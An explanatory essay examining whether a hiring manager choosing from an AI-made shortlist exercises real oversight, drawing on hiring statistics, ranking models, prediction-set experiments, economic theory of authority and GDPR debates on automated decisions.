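# Does a human choosing from an AI-made shortlist exercise real oversight?

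## How an AI-made shortlist works and which errors a final choice can reach

An AI-made shortlist is a small set of options that a model picks from a larger set for a person to choose from. Employers use such lists to fill jobs, some doctors get them as suggested diagnoses, and search engines show them as results. Because a person makes the final choice, organisations often call this human oversight of the AI. Most of the evidence on whether that description is accurate comes from hiring, where researchers have measured the quality of selection for about a century.

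Suppose an employer has one vacancy and 200 applicants. A model scores all 200 and passes five to a manager, who reads their applications, interviews them and hires one. The 200 applicants are the *pool*, meaning every option the employer had before filtering. The model is the *filter*, which determines the options the human sees. The five applicants are the *shortlist*, and the manager's pick is the *final choice*.

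These proportions are realistic, though the cut to five is somewhat harsh. *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here*, from the recruiting software company Gem, draws on 165 million applications and puts the share of applicants who get the job at 0.5%, or one in 200. At the rate given in the Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026), ten of those 200 applicants would get an interview. The article attributes the vast majority of rejections to AI filtering.

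### From 200 applications to one hire

Employers filter because reading takes time. At three minutes each, 200 applications take a recruiter ten hours, and 200 is no longer a large pool. Royle (2026), in *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants*, reported an average of about 254 applicants per job on the hiring platform Greenhouse, with tens of thousands for a single opening at some famous companies. The software firm Employ counted 257.6 applications per job in 2025, up from 207.2 a year earlier, according to HR Dive (2026). For British graduate jobs, which draw fewer applications, Lai and Hooley (2025), in *Student Recruitment Survey 2025*, found a mean of 140 per vacancy and a median of 97. The average two decades earlier was 38.

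In *The application explosion*, Tyler (2026) attributes the British rise in job applications to a weak job market, candidates who apply first and decide later whether they want the job, looser academic requirements, and AI tools that make CVs and cover letters quick to produce. She writes that some employers now let automated threshold scores determine who progresses.

Employers use filters that assess different material. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asked more than 30 employers about their tools. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, the tools score CVs and written applications, answers to interview questions, interview transcripts, and performance in psychometric tests or computer games. Some employers also ask applicants yes/no questions before the filter runs, such as whether they have the right to work in the UK. Recruiters call these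 "kill questions" because a wrong answer ends the application, regardless of the rest of it.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial filter made by the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on at least 50 people already doing the job and on random profiles from its own database. The model then scored each new applicant's play from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 meant "recommend" and a score below it meant "do not recommend", though some clients preferred a red, yellow and green display or five tiers. In data from 2018 to 2022, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5, and a hiring manager was unlikely to consider those further.

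A threshold like this passes everyone who clears it. The average position in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications, so roughly 1,400 people would get a "recommend" and the employer would still have to cut many of them. The filter in the running example instead ranks the 200 scores and passes on the top five, however close the sixth is.

Other tools score the CV itself. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* tested two such platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026 by sending ten identical CVs to ten identical job listings. The scores varied on both platforms, and on Talenteria they varied enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. Generic CVs written by ChatGPT also outscored human-written ones, despite naming no specific employer or university.

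A filter is usually judged by its *validity*, the correlation between a score or rating and the quality it should predict, such as job performance a year later. A validity of 0 means the scores predict no better than chance, and 1 means they predict quality perfectly. Researchers measure the validity of a manager's interview ratings in the same way. If a score changes when the same CV is submitted twice, part of the score is chance, which lowers its validity. The pymetrics models learned to tell current staff from random people, which is different from telling good staff from bad, and Bommasani and colleagues did not measure how well the games predict performance.

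The file the manager opens holds five names, perhaps with a score or a colour beside each. She reads, interviews and hires from these five. The other 195 applicants get a rejection, possibly without anyone having read their applications. The regulator, the ICO, tells applicants in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that high scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager, while an employer may reject an application below the threshold before a recruiter can review it.

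### Which errors the manager can correct

A filter can pass a poor applicant or remove a good one. If a poor applicant is on the list, the manager can spend an hour interviewing them and then hire somebody else. She can do nothing for a good applicant whom the filter removed, because she is choosing only among the five people on the list. This second error, in which the filter removes a good item before the human sees it, is a *wrongful rejection*.

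A manager choosing from a shortlist can hire no one better than the best person on it, however skilled she is. If the filter has dropped the eight strongest applicants and kept the ninth, even a manager with flawless judgement will hire the ninth.

When the list has a fixed length, each strong applicant wrongly left out is replaced by a weaker one wrongly included. Suppose a shortlist of five omits two of the five strongest applicants and includes two weaker ones instead. The manager can recognise the weaker two and reject them, but that does not restore the missing two, so in effect she is choosing from three. The employer may lose little if one of those three is as good as anyone in the pool, but the two missing applicants have lost their chance of the job either way.

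Some systems let the manager get around this limit by reopening the pool and reading applications that the filter removed. Employers sometimes look further down the ranking when there are few applications. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research in which applicants from the bottom half of a ranking made the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time. They consider a full manual review infeasible at 2,404 applications per position.

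She can also ask for a new list. If it contains the next five names, she sees places six to ten but still misses a good applicant in place 140. If she changes the criteria, say by dropping a degree requirement, someone ranked far down may make the list, but she has to guess which criterion kept good applicants off it. Or she can reject all five, which prevents a bad hire but leaves the job empty, and she won't find anyone the list missed until she also reopens the pool or asks for another list. Unless she does these things routinely, she needs a reason to suspect that a better applicant is missing, and she is unlikely to find one in a list of five decent candidates.

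Access to the whole pool may also make little difference in practice. In one example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager can see candidates in all three colours but prioritises the green ones, may review some amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The red candidates are rejected because of their low scores, even though the manager could have chosen any of them.

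Nobody knows how common wrongful rejections are, since employers rarely assess the people they have turned away. Kitson (2026), in *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*, reported that 89% of employers in the UK and Ireland believe they have rejected real candidates because their applications seemed fake or AI-generated. This figure measures employers' beliefs, not the number of wrongful rejections, and may include rejections by people as well as by software.

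### The same structure outside hiring

*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models an algorithm that ranks *n* items and shows a human the top *k*. The human picks one of these and cannot choose any of the other *n* − *k*. In the running example, *n* is 200 and *k* is 5. When *k* is 1 the algorithm decides alone, and when *k* equals *n* the human does, so the length of the list determines how the two share the decision. The paper's main illustration is a doctor who labels a medical record by picking from the few labels an algorithm ranks highest. News recommendation and route planning have the same form.

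They also mention looser versions, in which the human works down the algorithm's ranking and stops at an item she likes. A search engine is closer to this, since the user can open the second page of results. A real doctor can also think of a diagnosis that the software left off its list.

When a foundation has a model score grant proposals and sends the top 30 to its panel, the shortlist works as it does in the hiring example. A less familiar case is a programmer asking an AI agent for three ways to repair a fault, or a scientist asking one for ten research ideas. The pool then consists of all the plans or ideas the agent could have proposed, most of which were never written out. The human can ask for more, but there may be no rejected options to review.

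### How common AI screening is

Published estimates of AI use in hiring range from about a quarter of organisations to more than 90%, and much of the spread comes from what each survey counted. SHRM, the American association of human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for its *State of AI in HR Full Report*. It found that 27% of their organisations used AI for recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in HR, rising to 60% among the largest organisations. British graduate recruiters had adopted AI more slowly. Lai and Hooley found that 94% of employers who screened CVs in 2024/25 did so entirely by hand. AI was most common in game-based tests, where 15% relied on it fully.

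Companies that sell help with résumés report much higher numbers. Resume Genius' *AI Impact on Hiring 2026*, a survey of 1,500 American hiring managers and hiring team members, reports that 87% of managers use AI in at least one part of recruitment, most commonly for screening résumés (58%). MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026), a poll of 1,000 HR employees, puts the use of AI in hiring decisions at 73%.

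The World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane*, which promotes an AI interviewer, makes the widely repeated claim that more than 90% of employers filter or rank applications automatically, but gives no source. The figure covers "some form of automated system", so it might include employers that use only a single question to reject applicants automatically. SHRM's 27% is probably the best guide to organisations in general, but it may well understate how often applicants encounter AI, because the largest employers use AI the most and probably receive a large share of all applications.

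The answers differ even more on whether a person checks the rejections. In the MyPerfectResume poll, 65% said that AI automatically rejects applicants before a human reviews them, according to WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026). CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that only 6% of managers in another Resume Genius survey said that AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. In a third survey, which HR Dive covered, 26% of companies required human oversight of every rejection. Differences in wording and sampling must explain some of this. But a manager who hires from a shortlist of five could also truthfully say either that a human made the hire or that no human looked at the other 195 applicants.

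Employers tend to emphasize the final hiring decision. Most of those who spoke to the ICO said that their tools only support decisions, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), while the regulator holds that a human must be able to influence a decision before it takes effect. Oversight in the ordinary sense requires much the same. Saying that the manager oversees the filter implies that she can notice its mistakes, including those among the 195, and correct them before they take effect.

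## The case that the final choice is real oversight

People who consider choosing from a shortlist to be human oversight usually point first to the chooser's authority. In the hiring example, the manager can turn down all five applicants, and nobody gets the job until she agrees. If the new employee does badly, the manager's boss will ask her for an explanation.

People often choose from a list that somebody else prepared. A minister picks among options that officials drafted, and a head of department interviews the people a recruiter sends, yet most people would say that the minister and the head of department made the decision. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) gives the example of a pilot, who flies the plane even though automated systems prevent certain actions. Similar reasoning underlies proposals that advanced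 AI should only offer options and leave the choice to people.

### Scarce attention

The manager would need ten hours to read all 200 applications. If she has only two hours and no filter, she can read 40. If those are the first 40 to arrive, the best applicant has roughly a one-in-five chance of being among them. A filter that shortlists the best applicant more often than that improves her chances of finding that person, and it lets her spend 24 minutes on each shortlisted application instead of three. Defenders therefore compare the filter with a manager who reads a fifth of the applications, because managers rarely read them all.

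Donahue and colleagues build the same limit into their model of shortlists, in which the human is "bandwidth-limited" and cannot consider the whole pool. Scarce attention explains why something has to narrow the pool, but not whether the manager's choice improves on simply hiring the filter's top-ranked candidate. They also use the model to study that question directly.

### Why two imperfect rankings can beat one

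In the model, an algorithm passes its top *k* of *n* items to a human, who picks one. The goal is to pick the best item, but the algorithm and the human each make random errors in ranking the items. Donahue and colleagues ask when the two together pick the best item more often than either would alone.

They describe the errors with the Mallows model, a standard formula for noisy rankings. Count the pairs of items that a ranking puts in the wrong order and call that number *d*. The probability of the ranking is then

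P(ranking) = e^(−φ*d*) / Z

where φ (phi) is the accuracy of whoever does the ranking and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every extra pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by the same factor. When φ is close to 0, all orders are about equally likely, and when φ is large, the correct order nearly always comes up.

Take three applicants, A, B and C, where A is the best and C the worst. If φ is 1, the six possible rankings have these probabilities:

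| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 48.6% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 17.9% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 17.9% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 6.6% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 6.6% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 2.4% |

An algorithm or a manager with this accuracy would put A first 66.5% of the time. Suppose the algorithm instead passes its top two to the manager, who is equally accurate but makes her errors independently. The shortlist is A and B 66.5% of the time, and she then picks A with probability 73.1%. It is A and C 24.5% of the time, and the probability rises to 84.4% because C is easier to tell from A. Together they pick A 69.3% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than either would alone.

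When the algorithm narrows the list, it drops A 9.0% of the time. The manager would have picked A in about two thirds of those cases, so this lowers her chance of picking A by 6.0 percentage points. But the algorithm also sometimes drops the applicant she would wrongly have preferred to A, which raises her chance of picking A by 8.8 points.

Donahue and colleagues prove that when the list has two items and both parties are equally accurate, the pair always does better than either would alone, however large the pool. Their proof pairs each case in which the algorithm ranks the best option, A, second and the manager rescues it with a case in which the algorithm ranks A first and the manager wrongly rejects it. Swapping A with the algorithm's first choice in both rankings turns the first case into the second. The swap removes one error from the algorithm's ranking and adds at least one to the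 manager's, so the second case is never more likely than the first.

With three applicants, almost all of these matched cases cancel out exactly. The whole gain comes from the case where the algorithm ranks them C, A, B and the manager ranks all three correctly. That happens 3.2% of the time, while the matching spoiled case happens 0.4% of the time. So the manager improves the result by noticing when the algorithm has ranked the worst applicant first, which can fairly be called catching an error.

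Equal accuracy is a favourable assumption, however. With three items and a shortlist of two, a manager who is right 66.5% of the time alone still chooses better with a shortlist from an algorithm that is right only about 60% of the time. But a manager who is less accurate than the algorithm hardly ever improves on the algorithm's own choice. If the algorithm is right about 71% of the time, the employer does slightly better by letting it choose than by giving the same manager the final choice. The model therefore supports giving a human the final choice mainly when the human judges at least about as well as the algorithm.

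### How anchoring reverses the result

The gain also depends on the manager forming her own view. Donahue and colleagues run the model again with *anchoring*, the pull of the filter's scores or order on the human's judgement. A weight between 0 and 1 sets its strength. At 0 her errors scatter around the true order, as before, while at 1 they scatter around the algorithm's order, which she takes as the truth.

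Under full anchoring, the pair always does worse than the algorithm alone, for any list of two or more and however accurate the algorithm and the human are. In the three-applicant example, the manager now picks the algorithm's first choice 73.1% of the time, whoever it is, so she picks A only 26.9% of the time when the algorithm ranks A second. The pair's success rate falls to 55.2%, because she no longer has any independent information for catching the algorithm's errors and still makes errors of her own.

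When the human was partly anchored to the algorithm's ranking in simulations with five items, the two together could still do better than either alone if the anchoring was weak or the list was short. When the anchoring was strong, the best list sometimes had only one item, meaning that the algorithm should decide. An employer can weaken the anchoring by hiding the scores and shuffling the names, but how much managers rely on a ranking in practice has to be tested in experiments on deference to AI recommendations.

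### When a filter with different preferences helps

Donahue and colleagues assume that the human and the algorithm agree on what is best and differ only in their errors. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Its algorithm, called a curator, may rank the options differently from the person even when it makes no random errors.

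In their example, a driver named Alice has three possible routes. She likes route 1 best, then route 2, then route 3, but 10% of the time she mistakes route 2 for the best. Choosing alone, she takes route 1 90% of the time. A map app with exactly her preferences would show her routes 1 and 2, and she would still choose the wrong one 10% of the time. An app that shows routes 1 and 3 removes the only route she confuses with her favourite, so she always picks route 1.

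Song and colleagues show when this works in general. If only the favourite has value to the person, the most helpful curator ranks it first and the others in reverse order, so that the weakest alternatives appear next to it. Moving the favourite down always does harm. When other options have value too, misordering those worth almost as much as the favourite can do harm. Misordering options further down the ranking can also harm people who are very unsure of their own preferences, though not if it is among the options they value least.

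The paper also extends the case for shortlists to longer lists. When the human and the algorithm are equally accurate and agree on the items the human values, the human does better choosing from any list longer than one item and shorter than the whole pool, such as five out of 200, than choosing alone. Under these assumptions the algorithm alone does exactly as well as the human alone, so the pair also does better than the algorithm alone.

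The benefit is less certain when one filter serves many people with different tastes. Song and colleagues used the recorded preferences of about 5,000 people to simulate menus offering three of five kinds of sushi. Past a certain point, a fixed menu helped fewer people as they got better at recognising what they liked.

This work is encouraging for defenders of the shortlist because a filter need not share the manager's priorities exactly. But the route example is an odd model of oversight. Alice does better because the app removed her most tempting mistake, and she doesn't need to know what it removed. If a filter sent the manager one excellent applicant and four hopeless ones, she or almost anyone else would make the right hire nearly every time.

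### Experiments that limited people's options

Researchers have tested shortlists of possible answers, called prediction sets. A model scores every answer, and the set contains those above a cutoff. In conformal prediction, the designers use examples with known answers to choose the cutoff, so that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. The set is short when one answer scores far above the rest and longer when several score about the same.

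*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed requiring experts to choose from an AI-made shortlist. Ordinary advice helps only people who can tell when to trust it, but choosing from a fixed shortlist does not take that skill. The paper tested the idea on simulated experts.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez then tested an image model's shortlists on 2,751 people, who made 194,407 guesses about what distorted photographs showed. Each photograph had 16 possible answers, such as bear, oven and truck. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the model alone was right 84.8% of the time. In a strict version, participants could choose only from the shortlist. In a lenient version, they could also click "Other" and pick any remaining answer.

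People who had to choose from the set (the strict version) were more accurate than people who could overrule the filter (the lenient version) across the whole range of cutoffs that gave competitive results. The explanation offered is that people in the lenient version missed a right answer that was in the set more often than they found one that was missing from it. This only suggests why the strict version did better, because some people would also have missed the right answer in that version.

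Other researchers have left people free to ignore the set. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered trial with three tasks: naming objects in photographs, identifying the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. Participants got no help, the model's top three answers, or a conformal set, which varied in length. Both lists contained the right answer about equally often, but people were more accurate with the conformal sets than with the top three in every task. For photographs, the conformal sets averaged 1.68 answers. The researchers also withheld the model's scores and ranking, so participants had less to anchor on.

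A fixed list of five, as in the hiring example, is closer to the less helpful kind, because it gives the manager five names whether one applicant stands out or thirty are equally good. The trial also gives reason to be cautious about the argument from attention, since the lists did not always make people faster. But those tasks had at most 20 possible answers, and a manager facing 200 applications would surely save time with a shortlist.

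It is unclear how people should use a prediction set when they are free to choose an option outside it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use is "underdefined", particularly for experts who have information the model lacks. Still, there is some evidence that a list of suggestions helps professionals. Physicians and nurses improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases when they used a Google tool that suggests possible skin conditions, according to a study cited in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024).

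A later experiment, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), limited people's options over a series of decisions. In it, 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At every step the player put out one burning tile, and the fire then spread at random to neighbouring trees. An AI agent trained on 150,000 simulated games scored every burning tile, and the game stopped the player from choosing tiles with low scores.

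A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how far below the top score a tile could fall and still be available to the player, apart from a little random variation. At 0 the player could essentially only do what the AI would have done, and at 1 the player could put out any burning tile. The researchers tried around forty settings and got the best results at about 0.1, where players scored 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI alone.

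The second figure matters more for judging the value of the human's choice. The AI alone beat unaided players by a wide margin, so most of the 29.65% came from the AI, and the players' choices added the last 2.31%. Even that may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best of many settings after seeing the results. But the difference was statistically significant, and, as defenders of the shortlist would predict, people improved on a system that was much better than they were.

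The method's range of settings includes full AI control and full human control, so the best setting cannot do worse on average than either. But to find that setting, Straitouri and colleagues needed the final score of every game. An employer tuning the length of a shortlist this way would have to hire people from lists of different lengths and measure how well each hire performed.

### Better results without the power to correct

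These findings show how often a person and an AI reach a good result together, but they do not establish that the person can correct the AI. In the strict version of the image experiment, participants had to choose from the set, so they were certain to be wrong when it lacked the right answer. Participants in the lenient version could choose an answer outside the set, much as a manager can reopen the pool, yet they did worse on average.

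Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez estimated how often restricting people's choices makes them fail where they would have answered correctly alone, which they call "counterfactual harm". Every version of the system that restricted the choice caused some harm, and the most accurate versions caused it in more than 1% of cases. The estimate assumes that anyone who finds the right answer in a long list would also find it in a shorter one, which no experiment can verify for an individual decision. In hiring, the equivalent harm is wrongly rejecting someone the manager would have chosen.

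The three-applicant example shows both effects. The pair picks the best applicant more often than either party alone, and the manager corrects some of the algorithm's mistakes in ranking the applicants on the list. But in 9.0% of cases the algorithm leaves A off the list, and she corrects none of those mistakes. Donahue and colleagues describe a system in which "neither the human or algorithm has ultimate say", which is a weaker claim than employers make when they say the human decides.

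A defender could reply that an employer who hires better people has no reason to care which mistakes the manager could have reversed. That is a reasonable argument for using shortlists, but it justifies the manager's oversight role only as long as her choice improves the result. In the model, her final choice makes the result worse overall once the algorithm is modestly more accurate than she is. By the same reasoning, the employer should then hire the algorithm's first choice without asking her.

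## The case that the filter decides, and the case that it depends on conditions

An applicant whom the filter ranked 140th never reached the manager, so the filter decided her outcome. The defence of the shortlist starts from the manager's final choice, which made no difference to her.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts *solely automated decisions*, in which no human had a meaningful part, when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The rule is fairly easy to apply when one program makes one decision. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) examine how it applies to a process with several stages, some automated and some manual, which people leave at different points.

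### How one process can be automated for some people and human for others

A process can have adequate human involvement as a whole even if no human considers some of the people in it. In the hiring example, an inspector who sat in on the manager's interviews would see her judge five applicants carefully, but only software assessed the other 195 of the 200.

Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, gives two examples from immigration of decisions split between software and officials. Under the rules of ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who don't need a visa, software approves an application if its checks find nothing; otherwise, an official reviews the application and decides. Norway's immigration directorate also automates only approvals in family immigration and citizenship cases, and caseworkers handle the rest. In both systems, nobody is refused unless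 a human has looked at the case. With a shortlist, however, the manager reviews only the applicants the software favoured, so the others are rejected without human review.

It is also unclear which step in such a process counts as the decision. From 2015 to 2020 the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials examined the riskier groups more closely. When campaigners challenged the tool in court, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", and then withdrew the tool before a hearing. An employer could similarly say that its filter only allocates the manager's time, but officials still considered every visa application, whereas the manager spends no time on 195 of the job applicants.

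Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, argue that "decision" should include a recommendation or ranking that leads to a particular result for someone. Otherwise an organisation could escape the rule by putting a human anywhere in the process, however little that person did. They acknowledge the objection that "solely" loses its meaning if every score a human later considers is itself an automated decision. This objection is weaker against a shortlist, since nobody later considers the scores of the 195 candidates left off it. The law is still developing, but the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* says a tool counts as mere support only if a human decides on each candidate at every stage.

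It is also unclear whether "significant" refers to effects that could happen or only to those that did. There is one vacancy, so at most one of the 195 rejected applicants would have got the job without the filter, and nobody can say which one. Nearly all the rejections were therefore harmless if only actual effects count, but if possible effects count, all 195 people lost their chance of the job without a human considering them.

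Binns and Veale also warn that automation early in a process can rule out later outcomes whatever the human does, and that focusing on the final step can hide this. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed their article for Jotwell in 2022, thought the focus on the final step was perhaps the most significant of their five difficulties, because earlier automated decisions shape the options that the last person sees. Binns and Veale do not propose a general rule that the filter decides. They expect courts and regulators to struggle to find a reading of the law that is clear, fair and consistent.

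In a single organisation the question can be easier to answer. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, studied how a municipality might add an AI recruitment tool to its hiring. They mapped each step that a candidate's information passes through, then traced each kind of rejection backwards to see whether any human had contributed to it. They compared three designs:

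- In the smallest, the tool takes in applications and checks mandatory requirements. Recruiters and the hiring manager score everyone who passes and discuss them at a selection meeting.
- In the middle one, the tool also does the scoring. All candidates reach the meeting, but the people there have an AI ranking in place of opinions they formed themselves.
- In the fullest, there is no meeting. Candidates above a threshold go on to tests and interviews, and the employer excludes the others "on AI judgment alone".

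The tool is identical in all three designs, and the hiring manager always makes the final choice, so we can't tell from that choice who rejected the other candidates. In the middle design, the answer depends on how people behave, because accepting the ranking takes no effort, while overriding it means reading each candidate's full assessment. Brännström and colleagues did their analysis before the municipality had integrated the tool, so they could show where people would be able to intervene but not whether they would. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) similarly describes the remaining oversight as nominal in a design where recruiters choose from a list that software produced alone.

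A defender could answer that by hiring one person, the manager rejected the other 199. In a sense she did, but she compared the person she hired with only four of them. Most of the remaining 195 would have failed under any method, so the filter may have been right to exclude them, but the manager still didn't judge them.

### Formal and real authority

Economists would call the manager's powers *formal authority* and her influence *real authority*. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines the first as the right to decide and the second as effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on information. A boss can always overrule her subordinate, but if he knows far more about the options and wants roughly what she wants, she does better to approve his proposal than to guess.

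In their model, the two of them look into several possible projects, and each either learns what every project is worth or learns nothing. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, the boss can expect a profit of

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*

where *B* is the profit from her best project, *E* is the probability that she learns the projects' values, and *e* is the probability that the subordinate does. The last term, *α* (alpha), is the share of *B* that she can expect from the project he likes best.

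Suppose *E* is 0.1, *e* is 0.9 and *α* is 0.8. The boss picks her own favourite 10% of the time. In 81% of cases only the subordinate knows anything, so she approves his proposal and he has real authority, although she keeps all the formal authority. In the remaining 9% neither knows anything and they do nothing. She is still right to approve his proposals, because she gets about 75% of *B* on average, compared with 10% if she acted only on what she had found out herself.

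A manager with a shortlist learns a lot about five applicants and nothing about the other 195. She has both formal and real authority over the five. She may also have the formal right to reopen the pool, but she has no information that would lead her to prefer anyone in it to the people on her list, so the filter has real authority over the 195.

Aghion and Tirole see a benefit in this loss of control, because a subordinate who expects the boss to accept his proposals has more reason to look for good ones. They also find that even well-designed organisations leave bosses overloaded. This partly supports the defenders of shortlists, because a busy manager may be right to rely on the filter. But deferring to an ordinary filter does not improve its search, so the employer saves time without gaining the extra effort a subordinate would make. The subordinate in the model also chooses which of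 his findings to report, which is more dangerous the further his interests are from the boss's.

### Whether setting the criteria counts as deciding

Employers can reply that people told the filter what to look for. A manager wrote the job description, HR decided that a nursing licence was essential, and somebody chose the threshold. If the software then removes every applicant without a licence, it applies a human decision, much as a clerk would.

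This is a good answer for simple rules. Someone who requires a licence knows exactly whom the requirement excludes and can defend it. Brännström and colleagues make the same distinction, since they find no rejections by AI judgement in the design that automates only mandatory requirements.

A score that software learned from data is harder to trace to a human decision. For example, nobody at the employers that used the pymetrics games decided how much a quick reaction should count. An employer that asks for the top five can't say what score an applicant needs, because that depends on who else applies.

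Even when people wrote the filter's rule and fully understand it, nobody reviews the individual cases it removes. Suppose a manager requires five years' experience of running a warehouse, and the filter removes someone who ran an army supply depot for ten. The manager set the rule and might well have made an exception to it, but she can't because she never sees the application. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a similar tension in public offices, where officials must follow rules to treat people alike but also respond to individual circumstances.

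In *Should we ban automated decisions?*, Adams-Prassl (2025) describes how people affected by a system can help shape it in advance ("before the loop"), challenge individual decisions afterwards ("after the loop"), or benefit from regular reviews of its overall effects ("above the loop"). He suggests that such safeguards could replace broad bans on automated decisions, partly because a human inside the process can make results worse. On his account, human influence over the criteria can be a useful safeguard. But an applicant whom the filter wrongly removed would still need someone to look at her case.

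Some processes combine the two. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, describes an analyst who reads each vacancy, chooses search keywords, reviews the profiles the platform returns and picks the shortlist. This analyst is much more closely involved than someone who sets a threshold once for thousands of applicants. But the analyst sees only the profiles the search returned, and the agency keeps no record of how analysts choose keywords or make the final selection, so nobody can later establish whether a suitable candidate was missing because of the platform or a badly chosen keyword.

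### Oversight as a matter of degree

A third position starts from the purpose of oversight rather than from who makes the decision. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), take that purpose to be mainly reducing risk. On their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Whether the manager meets each condition depends on whether she is supposed to reduce the risk that the employer hires a poor applicant or the risk that the filter wrongly rejects a good one.

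*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference. The manager can reject a bad candidate on the shortlist, but whether she can reverse a wrongful rejection depends on her employer's system. Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, from real options that are merely unattractive. If she can open the rejected applications and invite someone from them, she has a real option, even if it takes her a day. If the software has already sent the rejections and her employer ignores requests to reconsider, opening them is a pseudo-option.

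*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. She probably knows enough about the five applicants, but she can't learn from the shortlist whether other applicants were wrongly rejected.

Filtering can improve epistemic access if it selects the right cases. Sterz and colleagues suggest a tool that sets aside applicants whom the AI has clearly assessed fairly, so that the overseer can concentrate on the rest. A hiring filter selects the highest-scoring applicants, whose assessments are not necessarily the most doubtful. Someone looking for the filter's mistakes would probably want to see applicants just below the cut, or people with unusual careers, before the five with the highest scores.

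*Self-control* means being able to choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes paying attention. Five interviews don't strain her self-control much. Checking the other 195 applications would, because most of them would give her no reason to change anything. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the mind of someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles wanders because almost nothing happens. Paying attention is even harder when a system is usually right, because people reasonably turn their attention elsewhere.

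*Fitting intentions* means wanting to do what the role requires. In Sterz and colleagues' own hiring example, an HR manager must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness by the system. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable, the two duties conflict. The manager in the running example has a similar conflict, because she uses the filter and her employer has also called her its overseer. She wants to fill the vacancy, and once she has found a good person, looking for wrongful rejections only delays her.

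Making her answerable for the result may make her more careful, but if she must write a report each time she overrides the system, she may choose not to override it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) discusses the same four conditions and suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could encourage the right intentions. That might help a specialist reviewer, but it would not remove a hiring manager's conflict of interest.

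So the manager can effectively oversee whom the employer hires without effectively overseeing whom the filter rejects. This seems a better description than either "the human decides" or "the filter decides". The employer could also improve oversight of the filter by giving the manager time to search the pool, showing her some rejected applications, or having someone without a vacancy to fill review them. But the account is vague. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough in a given setting, so an employer can easily claim to meet every condition.

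They hold that their conditions of causal power, epistemic access and self-control together also make someone morally responsible. If the manager lacks causal power and epistemic access for the 195, she is not morally responsible for wrongful rejections among them, even if her boss holds her accountable for the hire. People seem to sense when they lack these two conditions. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants in an oversight experiment who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

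### Evidence before reliance

Green argues that organisations should not be allowed to simply assert that their overseers are effective. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, made up of 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of guidance, and ten policies on two disputed kinds of risk assessment tool. He found that most research suggested people could not reliably do what the policies expected of them. He concluded that the policies therefore made faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for harm to the staff who used them.

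He proposes instead that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The agency would then have to publish this justification and get approval after public review before using the system. Under his proposal, adding a human would not make an algorithm acceptable if it is untrustworthy or violates basic rights. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly calls for continuous checks on whether human control works. Such checks make sense for filters because both the software and the applicants change.

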